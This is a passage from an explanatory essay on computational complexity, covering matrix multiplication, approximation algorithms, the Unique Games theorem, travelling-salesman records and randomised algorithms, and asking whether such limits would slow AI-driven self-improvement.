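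The result is less impressive in actual numbers. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each fixed size, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. Under this bound, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, so the bound doesn't rule out a method that uses 2,000 times fewer. It also covers only exact products of arbitrary matrices, so a developer can do better by accepting small errors or by using matrices that are mostly zeros.

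### The Fourier transform

An algorithm with a better growth rate sometimes also has a small constant factor. The Fourier transform turns n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all n measurements, so computing them directly takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers use widely, splits the measurements into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results. There are log₂ n levels of halving, and combining takes about n steps at each level, so the total is about n log₂ n steps. For 2²⁰ measurements, roughly a million, that is 21 million steps instead of 1.1 trillion.

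In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a million measurements, this would save far less than one step in a billion.

### How AlphaEvolve sped up AI training

Developers can also speed up training without changing any exponent. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

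One of its targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices for Google's Gemini models. A chip has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, so the kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and works on a few at a time. To multiply two n × n matrices using tiles of b × b entries, it loads about 2n³/b numbers from slow memory. With b = 100, it loads a hundredth as many numbers as it would with single entries, but it still does n³ multiplications.

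Tiles have to fit into fast memory and suit the chip's instructions, so larger ones aren't always better. If an instruction handles 16 rows, a tile with 17 rows needs two instructions and wastes almost half of their capacity. The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a report on training at Meta, notes that each recommendation model uses thousands of shapes. Meta replaced its stored tables of good tile sizes with a formula that predicts a good size in microseconds.

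AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1% (Google DeepMind, 2025). These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel couldn't have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says the system reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

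AlphaEvolve's saving in Gemini's training came from the tiles, and its best-known mathematical result did much less. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792. By Alman and Yu's rule of thumb, this method would overtake Strassen's only at a size of around 10⁴⁰. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that, of 54 matrix sizes tested, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14.

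Other systems have since done similar work:

- Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels that run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads. In one case it combined a matrix multiplication with the next operation, so that the intermediate results never left the chip's fast memory. Development took hours instead of weeks.
- *Aster* (2026) worked on a kernel from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. It reduced the running time from an earlier AI system's 1,161 microseconds to 1,114, a saving of 4%. This took 70 rounds, starting from the best program of 94 previous ones.
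- *CAKE* (2026) raised the speed of a kernel for small matrices on Nvidia's B200 chip to an average of 1.334 times the reference over four shapes. On one shape its first version was 6% slower than the reference, and further work made it 2% faster.

These figures are for single kernels, so the effect on a whole training run is smaller. They also depend on how good the starting program was, which helps explain why Claude's speedups in Anthropic's test were so much larger.

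### Training already takes polynomial time

None of these systems had to solve an NP-hard problem exactly, because training is a polynomial-time task. For each token, or piece of text, a standard language model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, so training takes about six operations per weight per token, plus those needed for attention. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand times as much computing would allow about 32 times as many weights and 32 times as many tokens, as in the n² row of the table.

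The NP-hardness theorems about training concern finding the lowest possible error, so they don't limit how fast each step of gradient descent can become. Training can get faster through better kernels, faster chips, algorithms whose running time has a smaller exponent, and methods that need fewer steps.

Gains from constant factors run out. If a chip already runs at half its maximum operations per second, better kernels can at most double the speed of a given calculation. Beyond that, developers need a better chip or a calculation with fewer operations.

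## Ask whether a near-optimal answer is enough

Engineers often accept a wiring plan or timetable that is slightly worse than the best possible one. The NP-hardness theorems covered so far mostly concern exact answers, so they don't rule out fast methods for finding near-optimal ones. Such methods exist for some NP-hard problems, but for others even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

### Approximation ratios and schemes

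An algorithm's approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio between the value it finds and the best possible value. In a minimisation problem, a ratio of 2 means that the value found is never more than twice the minimum. In a maximisation problem, a ratio of 0.9 means that it is always at least 90% of the maximum.

An approximation scheme lets the user choose the accuracy. For every ε > 0, it provides a polynomial-time algorithm whose answer is within a fraction ε of the best. The running time may still grow rapidly as ε shrinks. A scheme that takes n^(1/ε) steps needs n¹⁰ steps to get within 10% of the best answer and n¹⁰⁰ steps to get within 1%. A fully polynomial scheme avoids this because its running time is also polynomial in 1/ε.

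The knapsack problem has a fully polynomial scheme. Given n items, each with a weight and a value, the task is to choose the set with the highest total value that stays within a weight limit. If the values are small whole numbers, a program can quickly find the exact optimum by recording the lightest way to reach each possible total value. If they are large, it can first round them down to multiples of εV/n, where V is the value of the most valuable item that fits. Each item loses less than εV/n, so any selection loses less than εV. The best selection is worth at least V, so the loss is less than a fraction ε of the optimum.

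After rounding, each value is at most n/ε units and the total is at most n²/ε units, so the program takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and an accuracy of 1%, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. Trying every selection would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### Vertex cover within a factor of two

Suppose a city wants to put cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. Finding the smallest number of cameras is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A simple algorithm repeatedly picks any street without a camera, puts cameras at both ends, and stops when every street has one. The streets it picks form a maximal matching, meaning that no two of them share a junction and every other street shares a junction with at least one of them.

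For example, a row of six junctions, a to f, has five streets: a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e and e–f. If the algorithm picks a–b, c–d and e–f, it puts cameras at all six junctions, although three cameras, at b, d and e, would be enough. If it picks b–c and d–e instead, it uses four.

The algorithm never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. In the example, no two of the streets a–b, c–d and e–f share a junction, so each needs its own camera and every solution needs at least three. In general, if the algorithm picks m streets, it uses 2m cameras, and every solution needs at least m. The algorithm also covers every street, because it keeps picking until no uncovered street remains.

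The algorithm loses its guarantee if it places only one camera per chosen street. If 100 streets lead out from a central square, this version might choose the outer end every time and use 100 cameras, while the original algorithm uses two and the best solution uses one.

The approximation ratio depends on how one states the problem. The junctions without cameras form a set in which no two share a street, so finding the fewest cameras is the same task as finding the largest such set. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions and needs at least 490 cameras, so the largest set has 510 junctions. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 might use 980 cameras, which leaves a set of 20. Reductions that preserve exact answers can therefore change the approximation ratio greatly, which is why NP-hard problems differ so much in how well algorithms can approximate them.

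### Cutting a graph with a random plane

A graph is a set of points with links between some pairs. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss puts half the links between the groups on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm with an approximation ratio of about 0.878.

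Their method starts by giving each point i a number xᵢ, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is then 1 if the link between i and j is cut and 0 if it isn't. Maximising the sum of this expression over all links is NP-hard.

The next step is to relax the problem by replacing each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in n-dimensional space. The product xᵢxⱼ becomes the cosine of the angle θ between two arrows, so a link scores (1 − cos θ)/2. Semidefinite programming, a standard method, can find in polynomial time arrows with very nearly the highest total score. That highest score is at least the size of the best cut, because two opposite arrows can represent +1 and −1 in any cut.

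The last step turns the arrows back into two groups by drawing a random plane through their shared starting point. Arrows on one side form one group and the rest form the other. The probability that the plane separates two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180°, so it separates arrows at right angles half the time and always separates opposite arrows.

| Angle between the arrows | Chance of cutting the link | Score in the relaxed problem | Chance divided by score |
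|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 150° | 0.833 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fraction in the last column is lowest near 133.6°, at 0.8786. This is the constant that theorists usually shorten to 0.878. Each link's chance of being cut is at least 0.878 times its score, so the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the total score, and therefore at least 0.878 times the best cut.

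In a triangle, for instance, no division cuts more than two of the three links. The best arrows are 120° apart and score 0.75 for each link, or 2.25 in total. The random plane cuts each link with probability 2/3, so it cuts two links on average, which is the optimum.

This algorithm raised the guarantee from about 0.5 to 0.878 on the same computers, which contradicts Yampolskiy's claim that approximate solutions will improve only with more hardware. The guarantee can be higher still if the graph has extra structure. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, consider graphs in which no point has more than d links. They shift the cutting rule slightly for each point according to its neighbours, which raises the guarantee by about 1/d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

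### How widely hard problems differ

Knapsack, vertex cover and Max-Cut are all NP-hard, and so are the other problems in this table:

| Problem | Guarantee of a polynomial-time algorithm | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | within any chosen ε of the best | the exact optimum |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the best | any fixed ratio above that |
| Max-3SAT | 7/8 of the clauses | any fixed ratio above 7/8 |
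| Vertex cover | twice the minimum | any fixed factor below 2 |
| Set cover | about ln n times the minimum | any factor lower by a fixed percentage |
| Clique | slightly better than 1/n of the best | a ratio of 1/n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0 |

Max-3SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that makes as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula true as possible. If each clause contains three different variables, only one of the eight ways to set them makes the clause false. A random assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some assignment satisfies at least that many.

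Set cover is the problem of hiring as few teams as possible to do n tasks, when each team can do only some of them. The greedy method repeatedly hires the team that can do the most remaining tasks. If k teams are enough for all the tasks, one of them can always do at least 1/k of those that remain. So after t hires, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t tasks are left, which is less than one by the time t reaches k ln n. For 1,000 tasks, the greedy method hires at most about seven times as many teams as necessary.

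Clique is much harder to approximate. In 2007 David Zuckerman proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish n-point graphs that have a clique of n^(1−ε) points from those whose largest clique has only n^ε. For a million people and ε = 0.1, this would mean distinguishing a network with a group of about 250,000 mutual friends from one whose largest such group has about four. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't show that the task is hard at this size.

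Graph colouring, which the online commenter linked to managing a computer's memory, is also hard to approximate. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that even when three colours are enough for a graph, finding a colouring with any fixed number of colours, such as 1,000, is NP-hard. For such a graph with n points, the best known polynomial-time algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours, which is about 16 for a million points, ignoring constant factors.

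If P differs from NP, Walsh was therefore right that even a superhuman intelligence could not approximate some problems well in the worst case. But developers may be able to avoid these problems. For example, when a program needs more of a chip's fastest storage than the chip has, the compiler can move some values to slower memory. The program loses some speed, but the compiler doesn't have to find a colouring with very few colours.

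### How theorists prove that approximation is hard

Cook's 1971 reduction doesn't show that approximating Max-3SAT is hard. It turns a problem with no solution into an unsatisfiable formula, but some assignment might still satisfy all but one of that formula's million clauses. An algorithm accurate to within 1% could not reliably distinguish such a formula from a satisfiable one, so the reduction doesn't rule out such an algorithm, even if P differs from NP.

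The PCP theorem, which theorists proved in the early 1990s, shows that this possibility fails for some level of accuracy. It provides a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to new 3-SAT formulas, with a fixed number δ > 0 that is the same for all of them:

- If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one.
- If the original is unsatisfiable, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − δ of the new clauses.

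A polynomial-time algorithm for Max-3SAT with a ratio above 1 − δ could tell the two cases apart, and so solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Most proofs that a problem is hard to approximate rely on creating such a gap.

PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". Suppose δ is 1% and somebody offers an assignment as evidence that the original formula is satisfiable. A checker can pick 500 new clauses at random and read only the values they involve, at most 1,500. If the original is unsatisfiable, at least 1% of the new clauses are false, and the checker misses all of them with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. The number of values to read doesn't depend on the length of the formula.

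In 2005 Irit Dinur found a proof that creates the gap gradually. An unsatisfiable formula with m clauses starts with a gap of at least 1/m, since at least one clause must fail. Each round combines neighbouring constraints into larger ones, so that one failure affects many of the new constraints, and then converts the result back to a standard size. This roughly doubles the gap and lengthens the formula by only a constant factor. About log₂ m rounds are enough, so the final formula still has polynomial length.

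Johan Håstad found the exact threshold for Max-3SAT by studying equations of the form x + y + z = 0 or 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the sum counts as 0 if even and 1 if odd. Random settings satisfy half of these equations on average. As Fei and colleagues state the result, for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold at once from systems in which at most ½ + ε can. The hardness depends on the small fraction of failures, because if all the equations can hold at once, ordinary algebra solves them quickly, as it does when learning parities from error-free labels.

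The number 7/8 comes from translating each equation into four clauses. The equation x + y + z = 1 rules out four of the eight settings of its variables, and each clause excludes one of these four. If the equation holds, all four clauses are true. If it fails, exactly one clause is false. When half the equations hold, the fraction of true clauses is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 7/8.

Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish almost satisfiable formulas from formulas in which barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can be true. He also proved this with fully satisfiable formulas in place of almost satisfiable ones. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than random settings achieve. As with Max-Cut, extra structure can make the problem easier. Buhai and colleagues note that if no variable appears in more than d clauses, known methods beat 7/8 by an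 amount roughly proportional to 1/√d.

### The Unique Games theorem

For other problems, these techniques left large gaps in which better algorithms might have existed. Before 2026, according to Fei and colleagues, the best NP-hardness result for Max-Cut excluded only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, while the algorithm achieves 0.878. For vertex cover, the best result excluded only factors below √2, or about 1.414, while the algorithm achieves 2.

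In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close many such gaps. In a unique game, each variable takes one of r labels and each constraint links two variables. For any label of one variable, the constraint allows exactly one label of the other. For example, the labels could be 0 to 4, with 0 following 4, and the constraints could be y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1. Going round the loop adds 3, so the three constraints can't all hold, but any two can.

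If all the constraints can hold at once, the game is easy to solve. An algorithm picks a label for one variable, works out the labels this forces on its neighbours, and continues through the graph. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries another of the r labels for the first variable. This method stops working if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, because nobody knows which ones to ignore, and one bad constraint can make every label worked out from it wrong.

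According to Khot's conjecture, for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels r for which the following two cases are NP-hard to distinguish:

- Some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints.
- No labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε.

With ε = 0.01, the choice is between a game that is 99% satisfiable and one that is at most 1% satisfiable.

Theorists proved many consequences of the conjecture while it was open. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that it implies 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. They translated unique games into graphs that are hard at exactly the angle where the random plane does worst. Graphs in which some division cuts about 84.5% of the links are hard to distinguish from graphs in which no division cuts more than about 74.2%. These two numbers appear in the 133.6° row of the table. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra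 extended the result to every problem whose goal, like that of Max-Cut and Max-3SAT, is to satisfy as many local constraints as possible. He showed that the conjecture implies relaxing to vectors and rounding gives the best possible ratio for each of them.

OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, in a large collection of results that its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a unique game in polynomial time, and a computer has checked it in Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) identifies the central new device as a way of encoding labels. Random noise rarely changes what a correctly encoded label decodes to, but it exposes a wide class of incorrect encodings. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called this encoding "alien craziness" in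 messages that Aaronson published the next day.

The result was exceptional even for this model. OpenAI estimates that the average result in the release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but Fortnow notes that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists raced to publish a milestone of their own after rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 11 September.

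OpenAI also released separate proofs of the limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover. They show that it is NP-hard to guarantee an approximation that beats a ratio of 0.878 for Max-Cut, or a factor of 2 for vertex cover, by any fixed margin. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the proofs start from older PCP-type results and do not use the Unique Games theorem.

These limits used to depend on Khot's conjecture, but now, like Håstad's, they hold unless P equals NP. AI systems confirmed these long-suspected limits on approximation in the same month that they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on solving problems exactly. The two results are compatible because the new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than polynomial time, whereas the Unique Games theorem rules out only polynomial-time methods. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer had already found an algorithm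 for unique games that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches zero as ε does.

People who argue for a complexity barrier can therefore cite a more secure theorem. If P differs from NP, no amount of intelligence will produce a polynomial-time algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee for these problems. Algorithms for other problems still have room for improvement. The same collection lists a new algorithm that takes a list of strings and finds a text that contains them all and is at most twice as long as the shortest such text.

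### A tour of 1.9 million cities

A guaranteed ratio has to hold on every instance, including ones that never arise in practice, so the gap between a solution and the best answer can be far smaller on a particular instance. To measure that gap without knowing the best answer, you need the solution and a separate proof that no solution can be better than some bound.

The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is a travelling-salesman problem with 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases. Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known tour, 7,515,755,912 metres long, in October 2025. The program Concorde established in 2007 that no tour can be shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471%, or about 3,538 kilometres, longer than the shortest possible one.

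Concorde's lower bound comes from a relaxation, like the upper bound in Max-Cut. The relaxation lets the salesman use fractions of a road, as long as the fractions at each city add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Every real tour meets this condition, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. This solution often consists of separate loops, so Concorde adds constraints that forbid them, which raises the bound.

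The best-known general guarantee is much weaker. In 1976 Nicos Christofides gave a polynomial-time method that finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the world tour, this guarantees only a length below about 11.3 million kilometres. If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed ratio unless P equals NP.

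The record tours also show how slowly the last improvements come:

| Date of the record | Length in metres | Excess over the 2007 bound |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 7,518,425,642 | 0.0826% |
| November 2008 | 7,515,947,511 | 0.0496% |
| October 2011 | 7,515,778,188 | 0.0474% |
| February 2021 | 7,515,755,956 | 0.0471% |
| October 2025 | 7,515,755,912 | 0.0471% |

Researchers shortened the tour by 2,478 kilometres between June 2003 and November 2008, but by only 22 kilometres in the 14 years after October 2011. The latest record saved 44 metres. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this problem to argue that gaining the last fraction of a per cent can take enormous amounts of computation.

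Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a shorter tour could close. Nagata's tour might already be the shortest, in which case the whole gap comes from a weak lower bound. In December 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour that was at most 0.076% longer than the shortest possible, according to the bound the University of Waterloo gave then. The 2007 bound reduced that figure to 0.055% for the same tour.

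Proving that a tour is the shortest can take far longer than finding one that is nearly the shortest. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs maps on which a relaxation of the problem gives almost exactly the right length, yet the Concorde solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of cities. The number of constraints needed to rule out separate loops also grows exponentially, and leaving some out gives a disconnected solution shorter than any real tour. Someone who needs only a nearly shortest tour on these maps could avoid this difficulty.

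### When the last per cent matters

A near-optimal answer is enough for self-improvement if finding the best one would make little difference to the next AI system. Suppose the best schedule for a training run takes 100 days, and a fast method finds one that takes 101. Finding the best schedule may be NP-hard, but failing to find it delays the next system by only a day. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one kernel was also useful, although nobody proved that the new kernel was the best possible.

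If an existing method is already within 1% of the optimum, however, a more intelligent system can't gain much on that task. It has to find improvements elsewhere, for example by changing the design so that there is less work to schedule.

Small losses can also accumulate. If 50 separate stages of development each achieve 99% of their best possible efficiency, and these efficiencies multiply, the whole process achieves 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its best possible efficiency. Perfecting every stage would make the process about 1.65 times as efficient, a substantial gain that developers could make only once.

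Whether a near-optimal answer is enough also depends on what one measures. In the earlier example of 300-step projects, a system that got 98% of steps right completed only about a twentieth as many projects as one that got 99% right. For long tasks, developers should therefore compare error rates or, better still, the number of finished projects. Training a network is also approximate optimisation, and a small reduction in the network's error can matter for the same reason.

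Other tasks need an exact answer. A proof with one false step doesn't establish its conclusion, and an encryption key with 99% of its digits right won't decrypt the message. Engineers who check a chip design may need to know whether any input produces a wrong result. If they translate this question into a 3-SAT formula, an assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses doesn't answer it.

An argument that self-improvement will be slow because exact optimisation is hard therefore fails for any task where a nearly optimal answer serves the next system almost as well. The argument passes this check if the task needs an exact answer, or if fast methods fall so far short of the optimum that the gap would hold back the next system. The approximation theorems alone can't show that such a gap exists, because they describe the worst instances. On the instances developers have, fast methods may come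 as close to the optimum as they did on the world tour.

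## Ask whether random choices help

The guarantee of a randomised algorithm, such as Goemans and Williamson's random-plane method, holds for every input. Errors come only from unlucky random choices, so running the algorithm again on the same input may succeed. In average-case analysis the input itself is random, and trying again doesn't help someone who gets a hard input.

### Repetition and error

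In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a randomised test for matrix products. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds's test picks a column r of n random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only about 3n² steps, because it only multiplies matrices by single columns.

In the earlier example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program gives 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test finds the mistake. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the test misses it. In general, if C has a wrong entry, switching one particular entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr. At least one of the two settings therefore exposes the mistake,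 so the test misses it at most half the time.

The test never rejects a correct product, so its error is one-sided. The chance that 20 independent runs all miss a mistake is at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, those 20 runs take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion multiplications for the schoolbook method.

Other algorithms can err in both directions. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class BPP, for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time", if some polynomial-time randomised algorithm gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes errors less likely. Three runs reduce a 33% chance of error to 26%, and 251 runs reduce it to less than one in a million. The starting probability of a right answer has to be clearly above 1/2, because at 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ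 a reliable majority would need roughly 4ⁿ runs.

### A random walk for 3-SAT

Repetition can also make use of an algorithm that rarely succeeds, as long as it succeeds more often than blind guessing. Uwe Schöning published such an algorithm for 3-SAT in 1999. As Schöning (2002), in *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart*, describes it, each attempt has three steps:

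1. Set each of the n variables to true or false at random.
2. If some clause is false, pick one such clause, choose one of its three variables at random and flip it.
3. Repeat the second step until the formula is true, or give up after 3n flips and start again.

In the earlier four-variable formula, setting a and c to true and b and d to false makes only the second clause false. Flipping any one of that clause's three variables satisfies the formula.

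We can work out how often an attempt succeeds by fixing one satisfying assignment and counting the variables on which the current assignment differs from it. A false clause must contain at least one of these wrong variables, because the satisfying assignment makes the clause true. Flipping a random variable in that clause therefore corrects a wrong variable with probability at least 1/3, and otherwise makes a right one wrong.

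Let x be the chance of ever getting one step closer to the solution, assuming the worst case of exactly 1/3. Either the first flip is right, or it is wrong and the walk then has to gain two steps, so

x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

This equation holds when x is 1/2 or 1. Wrong flips are twice as common as right ones, so the walk tends to drift away from the solution, and x can't be 1. Therefore x is 1/2, and a walk that starts with j wrong variables reaches the solution with probability (1/2)^j.

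The random start makes each variable right or wrong with equal probability. A right variable multiplies the chance of success by 1 and a wrong one multiplies it by 1/2, so the average factor per variable is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4.

With n variables and no limit on flips, the chance of success is (3/4)ⁿ. Successful walks take n flips on average, so at most a third of them take more than 3n. If each attempt stops after 3n flips, it therefore succeeds with probability at least (2/3)(3/4)ⁿ, and the expected number of attempts is at most 1.5 × (4/3)ⁿ.

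For n = 100, that is about 4.7 trillion attempts of up to 300 flips each. At a billion flips a second, these attempts take about 16 days, while trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments at the same rate takes 40 trillion years. The algorithm still takes exponential time, since ten more variables multiply the work by about 18. If each clause has only two terms, a flip is right at least half the time, and the walk finds a solution in about n² flips on average.

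If the formula has no solution, the algorithm never finds one, so again the error is one-sided. Schöning suggests stopping after 30 × (4/3)ⁿ attempts, which leaves about a two-in-a-billion chance of missing a solution.

Random moves also help practical programs that lack such a guarantee. *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) describes GSAT, a program from the early 1990s that always flips the variable whose flip makes the most clauses true. On some formulas it gets trapped unless it starts at the solution or one flip away. Its successor, WalkSAT, mixes in random flips, which let it escape, and it performed much better in experiments.

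Schöning's speedup can also be achieved without random choices. A deterministic program can choose its starting points so that every assignment is close to one of them, then try all three flips at each false clause. *A Full Derandomization of Schöning's k-SAT Algorithm* (Robin Moser and Dominik Scheder, 2010) refined this approach, bringing the running time arbitrarily close to (4/3)ⁿ. *Simpler Partial Derandomization of PPSZ for k-SAT* (Liu, 2020) gives the best bounds at that time as 1.308ⁿ with random choices and 1.328ⁿ without. At 100 variables, these differ by a factor of less than five.

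### Estimating a total from samples

Randomness helps most with estimating a sum or an average. Suppose a sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, each between 0 and 1. Adding them all is impossible in practice, but a program can average a random sample. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, the average of S samples misses the true average by more than σ with probability at most

2e^(−2Sσ²).

About 26,500 samples are therefore enough to get within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many terms the sum has. A deterministic program that read that many terms of a much longer sum, and knew nothing about the rest, could not guarantee this accuracy, because the unread terms might all be 0 or all be 1.

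For a given level of confidence, the error shrinks as 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. Getting within 0.001 would take about 2.65 million samples.

AI developers routinely rely on sampling. Each step of gradient descent normally estimates how to adjust the weights from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Developers also test models on samples of tasks. If a model can do 80% of all tasks of some kind, its score on a random 1,600 of them will typically be off by about one percentage point. Reducing that error to a tenth of a point takes 160,000 tasks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks reduces the number needed but doesn't change this ratio.

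Plain sampling fails when the important terms are rare. If one assignment in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies a formula, a sample of any practical size will almost certainly contain no satisfying assignment, so sampling doesn't solve 3-SAT.

### Counting perfect matchings

Cleverer sampling can count some rare objects. A perfect matching divides the points of a graph into linked pairs, with no point left over. Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 how to find one in polynomial time, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

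*Hidden Circuits and Exact Counting in Ordered Graphs* (2026) outlines how to turn random perfect matchings into an approximate count. Suppose four points a, b, c and d are all linked to one another. Once a is paired with b, c and d can pair up in only one way, so if a third of the sampled matchings pair a with b, the estimated total is 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3, which is correct. On a larger graph, the program removes a pair, repeats the estimate on what remains, and combines the fractions.

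Producing the samples is difficult because a random pairing of the points will usually include pairs with no link. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda solved this for bipartite graphs, where the points form two groups and links run only between them. *An Õ(n^3)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (2026) has since cut the running time to about n³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For general graphs, researchers had found examples on which similar methods take exponential time.

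An OpenAI model solved the general case of approximately counting perfect matchings in September 2026. *A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings* (Liu and Meng, 2026) gives a shorter proof. For any ε and δ, the algorithm's estimate is within a fraction ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

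The algorithm begins with a graph that has every possible link, where the number of perfect matchings is (n − 1) × (n − 3) × ... × 3 × 1. It then lowers the weight of the links that the real graph lacks in small steps, and uses samples to estimate how much the total falls at each step. Suppose the real graph has four points and every link except a–b. The total starts at 3. When the weight of a–b falls from 1 to ½, the one matching that uses it counts half as much, and the total becomes 2.5. As the weight approaches 0, the total approaches 2, the correct count.

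The algorithm produces the samples by keeping many matchings at once and exchanging parts between them. The links on which two matchings differ form closed loops. Swapping the links around one loop between the two matchings gives two new valid matchings.

A polynomial running time doesn't make this practical. For 100 points, the parameters in Liu and Meng's proof require more than 10³⁸⁵ matchings at each level of weights. They chose these parameters to guarantee success on every graph, and a program might work well with far fewer matchings.

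### How much randomness can save

Most theorists expect that P equals BPP, which would mean that random choices save at most a polynomial factor of time on yes-or-no problems. The main reason is a 1997 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson. They proved that P equals BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time, 2^O(n), needs circuits with exponentially many gates, at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0.

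The proof uses the hard problem to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. A polynomial-time algorithm using these bits behaves almost exactly as it would with real coin tosses. For an input of length n, the seed needs only about d log₂ n bits for some fixed d, so there are about n^d seeds. A deterministic program can try them all and take the majority answer. With a 20-bit seed, that means about a million runs.

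Nobody has proved the circuit lower bound, though most theorists believe it. *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* (2022) gives a short proof that hitting sets, a weaker tool than pseudorandom generators, would also be enough to remove randomness from algorithms that use little memory. The Impagliazzo–Wigderson theorem supports sceptics about fast AI progress, because it shows that if the circuit lower bound holds, random choices can save only a limited amount of time.

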